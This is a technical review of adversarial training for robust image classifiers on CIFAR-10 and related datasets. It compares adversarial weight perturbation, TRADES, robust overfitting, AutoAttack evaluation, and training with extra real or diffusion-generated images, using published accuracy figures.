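# Adversarial weight perturbation combined with extra and generated training data in robust image classifiers

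## Adversarial training and robust overfitting

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The standard defense is adversarial training, which at every step alters the training images to raise the network's error, then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. This helps, but robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, is far higher on the training images than on new ones. This difference is called the robust generalization gap.

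Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and additional training images both narrow the gap. AWP applies worst-case changes to the network's weights during training, as well as to the images. Each method raises robust accuracy when used alone, but whether the gains add up when one training run uses both is an open question. The second method may add less because both make the adversarial loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* to reduce this sensitivity directly, after noticing that several earlier improvements, including added data, already reduced it.

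### The attack and its limit

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. (CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but a hundred classes, so it has a tenth as many images per class.) Each pixel has three color values between 0 and 255. The usual limit on the attacker, ε = 8/255, allows each value to move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of an image at once, each in its own direction. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that researchers choose such limits so that the true class of the picture stays the same. They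 also assume that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to the image that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

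Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each color value to raise the loss. The update moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that exceeds the limit back to it. PGD-10 takes ten such steps and PGD-20 takes twenty. After the attack, an ordinary training update adjusts the weights using the altered images instead of the originals.

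For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks of 7 steps, each of size 2, with a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Their wide network classified 95.2% of test images correctly after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this clean accuracy (accuracy with no attack) to 87.3%, and the network's accuracy under PGD-20 was still only 45.8%.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that price adjustable. They split the errors under attack into two kinds. Some images the network misclassifies anyway. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change can carry them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each kind:

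$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, to penalize any change in the prediction when the attack turns $x$ into $x'$. The weight β, written as 1/λ in the original paper, sets the balance between the two terms. On a ResNet-18, a small standard network, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With the customary β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20 on a larger network, WRN-34-10 (a WideResNet of depth 34 and width factor 10).

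The second term doesn't use a label because it only compares the network's predictions on the clean and adversarial versions of an image. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, added images can therefore contribute to the robustness part of the loss even if they are unlabeled.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as is practical, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. In adversarial training, continuing too long can lower robust accuracy on new images. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of the small network above, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on training and test images rose together until about epoch 100. Test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate,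 then fell while training accuracy kept rising. By the end, robust accuracy was about 84% on the training set and 43% on the test set, a gap of 41 points. They report that the corresponding gap in ordinary training stays below 10 points.

This late fall in test accuracy is called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave the first full account of it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it in nearly every setting they tested. Robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% at the end of training on CIFAR-10, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on the much larger ImageNet dataset under a limit of 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the fall more gradual but did not prevent it, and they reached lower peaks. Wider networks did better overall but still lost accuracy late in training. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial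 Training* (2026) reports the same problem with a newer optimizer, where the network improved quickly at first and then lost much of its robustness by the end.

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy as training continues, while the robust generalization gap is the difference between robust training and test accuracy at a single point in training. A method can shrink the gap simply by keeping training accuracy low, so a smaller gap is useful only if training accuracy stays high. Among the five methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the smallest gap but not the highest test accuracy, because robust accuracy on the training set was only about 60% when training stopped.

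### Early stopping, and best against last

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training near peak robust accuracy, or equivalently to save the network at intervals and keep the best copy. Much of the apparent progress from better losses came from early stopping. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% robust accuracy with plain PGD training and early stopping, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES under the same 20-step attack. TRADES also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%.

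Choosing the best checkpoint by its test-set score is a mild form of cheating, because the test images then help to select the model. The proper way is to choose using held-out training images, which seems to lower the score only slightly. With 1,000 images held out, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score.

Papers in this field therefore often report robust accuracy at two checkpoints for each method. The best checkpoint is the saved model with the highest robust accuracy at any point in training, and the last checkpoint is the model at the end. The choice of checkpoint can change the size of a measured gain severalfold. On CIFAR-100, for example, Wu and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 27.22% for plain adversarial training at its best checkpoint and 20.82% at its last. With AWP, the figures were 30.71% and 30.28%, a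 gain of 3.5 points at the best checkpoint and 9.5 at the last. The larger gain comes mostly from reducing overfitting that early stopping would have avoided without AWP.

A method can eliminate robust overfitting without improving on other methods at the best checkpoint. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes a training method, BETA-AT, whose best and last checkpoints perform about equally. It clearly beats the usual methods at the last checkpoint but only roughly matches them at the best. Best-checkpoint figures are therefore the ones to use when judging whether AWP still helps once there is plenty of data, because a gain that appears only at the last checkpoint may be no more than a substitute for early stopping.

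Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting: penalties on large weights, cutout (blanking out a patch of a training image) and mixup (blending two training images). None improved significantly on early stopping, but combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy to 59.8%, about six points above early stopping alone on the same kind of network. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues also found that robust overfitting disappeared completely when they added 500,000 external images.

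Added data are either external or generated. External data are real images from outside the benchmark's training set, usually labeled by an ordinary classifier. Robust self-training (RST) labels them this way and trains on them together with the original images. Generated data are images from a generative model, usually one trained only on the benchmark's own training set.

### What the robustness figures measure

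A network is robust on an image only if no permitted change to the image leads to a wrong answer. Checking this exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers attack the network and measure the share of images it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and weaker attacks tend to give looser bounds. For example, the same network from Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

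Running PGD for more steps does not fully solve the problem. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is its fixed step size, which often doesn't suit the network. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. To demonstrate this, Croce and Hein divided a published model's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its classifications, and PGD became far more successful.

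Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using cross-entropy;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, only random changes and the network's outputs.

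AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, including one that fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

The better defenses lost less, but not all by the same amount:

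| Model (CIFAR-10) | Originally reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 62.5 | 59.53 | 2.97 |
| Early-stopped PGD training (Rice and colleagues) | 58 | 53.42 | 4.58 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |

Subtracting a constant from a PGD figure does not give the AutoAttack figure. Early-stopped training led TRADES by about 1.6 points on the reported numbers but by only 0.3 under AutoAttack. The order can also reverse. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, MART, a loss that puts extra weight on misclassified images, had higher accuracy than TRADES under PGD-20 (58.56% against 56.33%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (51.10% against 53.08%). An AWP gain measured with PGD therefore cannot replace one measured with AutoAttack, especially when the gain is a point or less. Half a point is 50 images on the CIFAR-10 test set, and Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation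 of up to 0.4 points between repeated runs.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which its maintainers measure themselves. They exclude some designs that tend to defeat attacks without making the classifier more robust, such as networks with random components. When someone finds a stronger attack, they list the lower accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 limit and 38 in the CIFAR-100 table. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

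The leaderboard also marks models that used extra data, which Croce and colleagues say "gives a clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy. In the version of the table they printed, however, the third-ranked CIFAR-10 model was listed as using no extra data even though it had trained on additional synthetic images. A model without the mark may therefore have trained on many generated images.

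## How adversarial weight perturbation works and what it gains without added data

Adversarial training searches for the change to each image that most increases the network's loss on that image. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a search over small changes to the network's weights. Each weight change affects the loss on every image at once, so AWP looks for the one that most increases the average loss.

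Write $\rho(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss of a network with weights $\theta$, meaning the average loss after the attack has altered every training image. Plain adversarial training minimizes $\rho(\theta)$. Wu and colleagues minimize this instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\rho(\theta+v)\qquad\text{with } \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Here $v$ is the change to the weights, $v_l$ is the part of it that falls in layer $l$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The size limit γ is usually 0.005 or 0.01, so no layer moves by more than about 1% of its own norm. The quantity being minimized splits into two parts:

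$$\rho(\theta+v)=\rho(\theta)+\big[\rho(\theta+v)-\rho(\theta)\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary adversarial loss. The bracket is the rise in loss when the weights move, which is small wherever the loss is flat around $\theta$. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, one reviewer objected that training could shrink the bracket by raising $\rho(\theta)$. That is true of the bracket alone, but AWP minimizes the sum, where $\rho(\theta)$ cancels and leaves only the worst-case loss. Because $v=0$ is within the limit, the worst-case loss can't be lower than $\rho(\theta)$, so minimizing it also keeps the ordinary adversarial loss down.

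### One training step

The inner maximum is too hard to solve exactly, so AWP approximates it with a single gradient step. For each batch of images, the default procedure is:

1. Attack the images with PGD-10, using the current weights $\theta$.
2. On the attacked images, compute the gradient $g$ of the average loss with respect to the weights.
3. Move each layer uphill along its own part of that gradient, as far as the limit allows:

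$$v_l=\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

4. Keep the same attacked images and compute the gradient of the loss again, now at $\theta+v$.
5. Take the usual training step with this second gradient, then subtract $v$:

$$\theta\leftarrow(\theta+v)-\eta\,\nabla\rho(\theta+v)-v$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the loss is the average over the batch. The two $v$ terms cancel, so the weights take one step from where they started, in a direction measured a short distance away. The finished network carries no perturbation.

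Consider a toy layer with two weights, 6 and 8, whose norm is 10. With γ = 0.005, the perturbation may move the weights by a distance of 0.05. If the first gradient is (0.3, −0.4), its norm is 0.5, and scaling it to length 0.05 gives $v$ = (0.03, −0.04). The perturbed weights are 6.03 and 7.96. If the gradient there is (0.5, −0.4) and the learning rate is 0.1, the training step leads to 5.98 and 8.00, and subtracting $v$ gives 5.95 and 8.04. A plain step with the first gradient would have given 5.97 and 8.04. The first weight moves further with the perturbation because the loss is steeper in that weight at the perturbed point.

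Step 3 uses only the direction of each layer's gradient, so every layer moves the full distance allowed, even if its gradient is tiny. AWP can also take several smaller steps and scale back the change to any layer that exceeds its limit. Wu and colleagues tried one, five and ten steps and found almost the same robust accuracy for all three. Repeating both the image attack and the weight step two or three times helped slightly but took much longer.

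AWP works the same way with other losses. With TRADES, the image attack is unchanged, and the weight perturbation then increases the full TRADES loss, including the term for classifying clean images.

The procedure has hardly changed since 2020. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), on fine-tuning models that handle both images and text, describes the same alternating procedure and calls AWP "a second adversary in parameter space." *SAFE* (2026) uses the same layer-by-layer limit to train brain-computer interfaces on data that stays with each user.

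### Why the limit is relative

The attack on images can change each color value by at most 8/255. A fixed limit like this wouldn't work for weights, because their typical size differs from layer to layer and the same change would be negligible in some layers and far too large in others.

A second reason to scale the limit to each layer's norm is that a network can compute the same function with differently scaled weights. These networks commonly apply a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 therefore doesn't change the outputs. If both layers start with norm 10, their norms become 100 and 1. A fixed limit of 0.05 would then let the first layer move by only 0.05% and the second by 5%. With γ = 0.005, the limits become 0.5 and 0.005, which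 are still 0.5% of each layer's norm, so the perturbation has the same effect as before.

### A flat minimum against a sharp one

Two sets of weights can have the same adversarial loss and differ greatly in how fast it rises nearby. Suppose training could settle at either of two minima, both with loss 1.0, and that around each one the loss grows as

$$\rho(\theta+v)\approx 1.0+\tfrac12\,h\,\|v\|^2$$

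where $h$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Let $h$ be 80 at the flat minimum and 800 at the sharp one. Plain adversarial training has no reason to choose between them. With the layer above, AWP moves the weights by 0.05, and the loss rises by ½ × 80 × 0.0025 = 0.1 at the flat minimum and by 1.0 at the sharp one. The perturbed losses are 1.1 and 2.0, so the flat minimum wins.

AWP would favor the flat minimum even if the sharp minimum fitted the training images better. With a loss of 0.5 at its bottom, the sharp minimum would still have a perturbed loss of 1.5. AWP therefore trades some fit to the training set for flatness. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (2021) proves that, in ordinary training, minimizing a closely related loss under the worst bounded weight change favors flat minima.

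The example also shows why γ must be chosen carefully. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so raising γ from 0.005 to 0.02 multiplies the penalty by sixteen. The flat minimum's perturbed loss would then be 2.6. A network that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a lower loss, about 2.3.

### The cost in time

Wu and colleagues report that AWP adds about 8% to training time. Adversarial training with PGD-10 needs eleven backward passes through the network per update, ten for the attack and one for the update itself. AWP adds one more, an increase of 9%. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted the 8% figure and expected training time to at least double, as it would in ordinary training, where each update needs only one backward pass. The small increase depends on reusing the attacked images in step 4. Running the cycle of image attack and weight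 step twice would take 23 passes, slightly more than double the original eleven.

### Gains under AutoAttack

In their main test, Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with γ = 0.005, and added AWP to three losses that use only the original 50,000 images. They also tried AWP with pre-training and with RST, which both use additional images. Each cell below shows percent accuracy without AWP, then with it.

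| Training loss | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07 → 85.57 | 56.10 → 58.14 | 52.60 → 54.04 | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 84.65 → 85.36 | 56.33 → 59.27 | 53.08 → 56.17 | 3.09 |
| MART | 84.17 → 84.43 | 58.56 → 60.68 | 51.10 → 54.23 | 3.13 |

These figures come from the best checkpoints, so early stopping has already removed most of the damage from robust overfitting, both with and without adversarial weight perturbation. The gains are well above the variation between repeated runs. Clean accuracy also rose slightly with TRADES and MART.

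Wu and colleagues' AutoAttack baseline for TRADES, 53.08%, probably comes from the network that Zhang and colleagues released rather than from their own training run, so the comparison may not be quite like for like. Croce and Hein measured the same figure on the released network, and Wu and colleagues say they compared their AutoAttack results with the leaderboard's. Their own TRADES network had 84.65% clean accuracy against 84.92% for the released one, which suggests that the two were trained separately. For plain adversarial training, they note that the baseline is a WRN-34-10, whereas the leaderboard's entry was a larger network.

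Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) later reran the comparison in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, training WRN-34-10 on the same losses with and without AWP. Under PGD-20, AWP raised plain adversarial training from 55.47% to 58.57% and TRADES from 56.05% to 59.20%. The gains were smaller under CW, a stronger attack that compares the network's output for the correct class with its highest output for a wrong one. There, plain training rose from 54.51% to 55.78% and TRADES from 53.67% to 55.92%. AWP therefore helped with both losses in a different laboratory and under a different attack, though for plain training the CW gain was less than half the PGD-20 gain. A model trained on CIFAR-10 alone can reasonably be expected to gain between one and three points of AutoAttack accuracy from AWP.

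There is less evidence for CIFAR-100. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lists a WRN-34-10 trained with AWP at 60.38% clean accuracy and 28.86% under AutoAttack. An attack that adapts to each defense lowered accuracy under attack only to 28.78%, so AWP's robustness there doesn't seem to come from confusing the attack. The list has no matching network trained without AWP, so AWP's gain can't be calculated from it.

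### Choosing γ

Wu and colleagues varied the size limit γ on a PreAct ResNet-18. Plain adversarial training and TRADES both improved clearly for γ between 0.001 and 0.005, though they peaked at different values. In a second experiment, on plain adversarial training, the useful range extended to 0.01. Below that range, AWP flattened the loss too little. At 0.02, the loss was flattest and the robust generalization gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

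Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the perturbation from an eighth of the usual size to eight times it. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones lowered it a lot. They argue that a large perturbation makes the network use too much of its limited capacity to resist changes to its weights. However, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), a network trained with too small a weight perturbation still overfitted.

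The best γ for 50,000 images may not be the best for a larger training set. If added data already prevents overfitting, a γ chosen without that data may be too large, and a comparison that keeps the same γ could make AWP look worse than it is.

### Why random changes don't do the same job

Adding random noise to the weights is a simpler way to seek flat minima, and Wu and colleagues compared it directly with AWP. A random direction in a space of millions of weights is almost never harmful, so the noise has to be very large to have any effect. On an already trained network, random noise raised the adversarial loss noticeably only at γ = 1, where the noise is as large as the weights, while AWP raised it more at γ = 0.005. When they trained with random noise, γ up to 0.3 brought almost no gain in robust accuracy, and accuracy began to fall from 0.6 upward. At γ = 1 the noise flattened the loss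 about as much as AWP at 0.005, but it also badly damaged the fit to the training images.

AWP appears to be more than a compute-heavy penalty on large weights, although it also tends to leave smaller weights in the deeper layers. The usual remedies against overfitting, including weight penalties, cutout and mixup, brought no real improvement over plain adversarial training, as in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. Under PGD-20, their best checkpoints reached between 51.6% and 52.9% accuracy, compared with 52.79% for plain adversarial training and 55.39% for AWP.

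### Prevented overfitting and the rest of the gain

AWP's gain on the same PreAct ResNet-18 depended on when training stopped. It was 2.6 points at the best checkpoint, where AWP reached 55.39%, and 10.3 points at the last checkpoint, where the model scored 54.73% with AWP and 44.44% without it.

As on CIFAR-100, most of the larger gain comes from preventing overfitting. Between the best checkpoint and the last, robust accuracy fell by 8.35 points without AWP and 0.66 points with it. Early stopping alone would therefore have recovered 7.7 of the 10.3 points. The remaining 2.6 points are an improvement over the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training.

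The paper gives two different values of γ for the same results. The section that introduces them gives 0.01, while the comparison with other regularizers gives 0.005. Yu and colleagues used 0.01 for plain adversarial training and 0.005 for TRADES, citing Wu and colleagues for both. Both values lie in the range where AWP worked on this network, so the split doesn't depend on which is right, but anyone trying to reproduce it should test both.

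The gain came with a drop in clean accuracy from 85.57% to 82.00% at the best checkpoint, much larger than the half-point drop on WRN-34-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, clean accuracy instead rose from 92.18% to 93.85%.

The table shows the gain in robust accuracy at each checkpoint for plain adversarial training on small networks. The attacks in the $L_2$ rows limit the norm of the whole change to an image to 128/255, rather than limiting each color value separately. The last row uses AutoAttack, and the others use PGD-20.

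| Source | Dataset | Gain at best checkpoint | Gain at last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.60 | 10.29 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 3.49 | 9.46 |
| Wu and colleagues | SVHN | 5.76 | 11.38 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 3.54 | 6.15 |
| Wu and colleagues | SVHN, $L_2$ | 5.70 | 2.70 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3.22 | 9.56 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 3.10 | 9.53 |
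| Yu and colleagues | SVHN | 6.27 | 10.03 |
| *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 8.5 |

The smallest best-checkpoint gain, in the last row, comes from the experiment with the most careful checkpoint selection. Its checkpoints were chosen using 500 images kept out of the final test, whereas Wu and colleagues took the highest test accuracy for each attack. AWP raised robust accuracy from 37.2% to 45.7% at the end of training, but only from 45.4% to 46.4% with early stopping. The test used only 1,000 images, so the one-point gain amounts to ten images, and each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The result is compatible both with no gain and with the 1.44-point gain that Wu and colleagues measured under AutoAttack on a larger network.

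In the same experiment, AWP made the model fit the training data less closely. At the end of training, the model from plain adversarial training classified 89.3% of attacked training images correctly, compared with 56.9% for the model trained with AWP. The AWP model's accuracy on new images was 8.5 points higher.

Yu and colleagues conclude that AWP's gain is "mainly due to suppressing robust overfitting." This holds for the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10, where about two thirds of the gain they measured disappears with early stopping, but it doesn't explain the gain at the best checkpoint. The clearest counterexample is SVHN under the $L_2$ limit, where robust accuracy fell further after its peak with AWP than without it (4.8 points against 1.8), yet the peak was 5.7 points higher. Yu and colleagues got the same pattern in their own rerun.

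The extra points most likely come from the later training that early stopping skips. AWP lets the network keep learning with much less harm. If so, added data could provide part of the same gain, because it also allows longer training.

Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), which lists flatness methods such as AWP among the remedies, shows that overfitting is much milder at an attack limit of 2/255 than at 8/255. AWP should therefore improve the last checkpoint less when attacks are weak.

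### Which images the perturbation needs

Yu and colleagues tested which training images make AWP work. They sorted the attacked images by loss and computed the weight perturbation from one group at a time. Using only images with a small loss, which the network already handles fairly well, was enough to stop robust overfitting, while using only images with a large loss failed to stop it and lowered robust accuracy. This fits the idea that the network overfits by memorizing easy images ever more exactly.

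Their modified method therefore ignores any image whose loss is above a threshold, which on CIFAR-10 is 1.7, or a probability of about 18% on the correct class. Early in training most images are above the threshold, so the method barely perturbs the weights. Once enough images fall below it, the method takes up to ten weight steps. On the PreAct ResNet-18, its best checkpoint reached 58.55% accuracy under PGD-20, three points more than AWP. On WRN-34-10 it led AWP by 4.3 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.8 under CW, so most of that lead disappears under the stronger attack.

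## What added images do to adversarial training on their own

AWP limits how closely a network can fit its 50,000 training images. Adding images makes the training set harder to memorize without changing the training method. Researchers have used three main sources of added images: real photographs with machine-assigned labels, samples from the diffusion model DDPM, and samples from the later diffusion model EDM.

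### Real images with guessed labels

Robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, asked how many of the extra examples need labels. They studied a simple case with two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, scattered around the centers $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Suppose $n_0$ labeled examples are enough for a mediocre ordinary classifier, one that is wrong at most a third of the time. When $d$ is large, a robust classifier needs more examples by a factor of roughly

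$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

ignoring constants and a logarithm. Carmon and colleagues proved that only the first $n_0$ need labels. The mediocre classifier guesses a label, +1 or −1, for each of the others, and the final classifier is the average of those points, each multiplied by its guessed label. Most guesses are right, so the average still points toward $\mu$, while the scatter cancels out as the points accumulate. If half the unlabeled points belong to neither class, the method needs twice as many relevant ones.

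For CIFAR-10, they took their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures gathered from search engines by keyword and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is itself a hand-labeled part of this collection, but most of the other pictures show none of its ten classes. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Train a classifier with eleven outputs, the ten classes plus "none of these," on CIFAR-10 and a million other pictures from the collection.
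2. Remove every picture that nearly duplicates a CIFAR-10 test image. About 65.8 million remain.
3. For each class, keep the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigns to it most confidently, 500,000 in all.
4. Train an ordinary, non-robust WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and use its predictions as labels for the new pictures. This labeler is 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set.
5. Train a new WRN-28-10 with TRADES, putting 128 original and 128 external images in each batch.

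With the external images, the WRN-28-10 reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against it. The released TRADES network, which is slightly larger, scored 84.9% and 55.4%. With early stopping and no external images, the WRN-28-10 reached 54.1% robust accuracy, so the like-for-like gain is about 8.4 points. Without either early stopping or external images, the step 5 settings gave only 50.8%, because robust accuracy fell late in training, which didn't happen with the external images.

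Added images can improve robust accuracy even when their labels and selection are imprecise. Many of the pictures selected as frogs and deer show neither animal, and robust accuracy still improved noticeably when only half of the added images were relevant. On SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labeled images, Carmon and colleagues hid those labels and used guessed ones instead. Robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 rose from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 external images gave roughly half the gain of 500,000, although the researchers warn that tuning problems make this comparison uncertain.

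### Images generated from the training set

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures, and many tasks have no comparable collection. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore used generative models trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Their best source was DDPM, a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

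They sampled five million images from each model. An ordinary WRN-28-10, 95.68% accurate on the test set, labeled every image and scored it by confidence. They kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images for each class, which made a set of one million.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y)\Big]$$

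Here $\hat y$ is the guessed label. Most papers call the weight $\alpha$ the original-to-generated ratio. The name is misleading, because a ratio of 0.3 means that original images make up 30% of each batch, or three for every seven generated ones.

At a ratio of 0.3, a batch of 1,024 images contains about 307 from CIFAR-10 and 717 from the generated set. PGD perturbs all of them, and the network is updated once using their average loss. An epoch is still 50,000 images, however large the generated set is, so it takes about 49 batches and contains 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 800 such epochs, using each original image about 240 times and each of the million generated images about 28 times. Their runs without added data lasted 400 epochs and used each original image 400 times. Both kinds of run made about 39,000 updates, because the batches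 without added data held only 512 images.

On WRN-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues measured these accuracies, in percent:

| Added images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.32 | 54.44 |
| 1 million from DDPM | 85.97 | 60.73 |
| 500,000 external | 89.42 | 63.05 |

The robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack plus one further attack, which barely changes them. All three networks used weight averaging. Adding DDPM images raised robust accuracy by about three quarters as much as adding external images did, but raised clean accuracy by only about a third as much.

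### Which generators stopped the overfitting

Of the three generators that Rebuffi and colleagues tried, only DDPM stopped robust overfitting. Robust accuracy still declined after the learning rate cut with images from BigGAN, which trains against a second network that separates real images from generated ones, and with images from VDVAE, which learns to compress and reconstruct images.

Gowal and colleagues added StyleGAN2, a later GAN than BigGAN, and a deliberately crude generator. They built the crude one by fitting a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each class and sampling from it, which produces colored blurs. They also measured how well each generator's images fill the space around the real ones. For each of 10,000 generated images, they used features from a trained network to find the nearest neighbor among the training images, test images and other generated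 images. With an ideal generator, the nearest neighbor would come from each group a third of the time.

| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbor also generated (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 117.62 | 99.65 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54 | 60.73 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, and lower is better. FID doesn't fully explain the ranking, since StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but its robust accuracy is 2.6 points lower. The neighbor measure ranks all five correctly, though StyleGAN2 and DDPM are close.

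The blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points over the 54.44% baseline, and Gowal and colleagues offer a theoretical account of why even such images can help. Some of the gain may be luck, because ten repeated baseline runs varied by 0.39 points and 0.93 is the gain at the best of several mixing ratios. The best mix contained 80% original images. With DDPM, by contrast, a network trained only on generated images did better than one trained only on the originals.

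Label quality again mattered less than one might expect. A WRN-28-10 trained on DDPM images still reached 58.15% when the classifier that labeled them was only 74% accurate.

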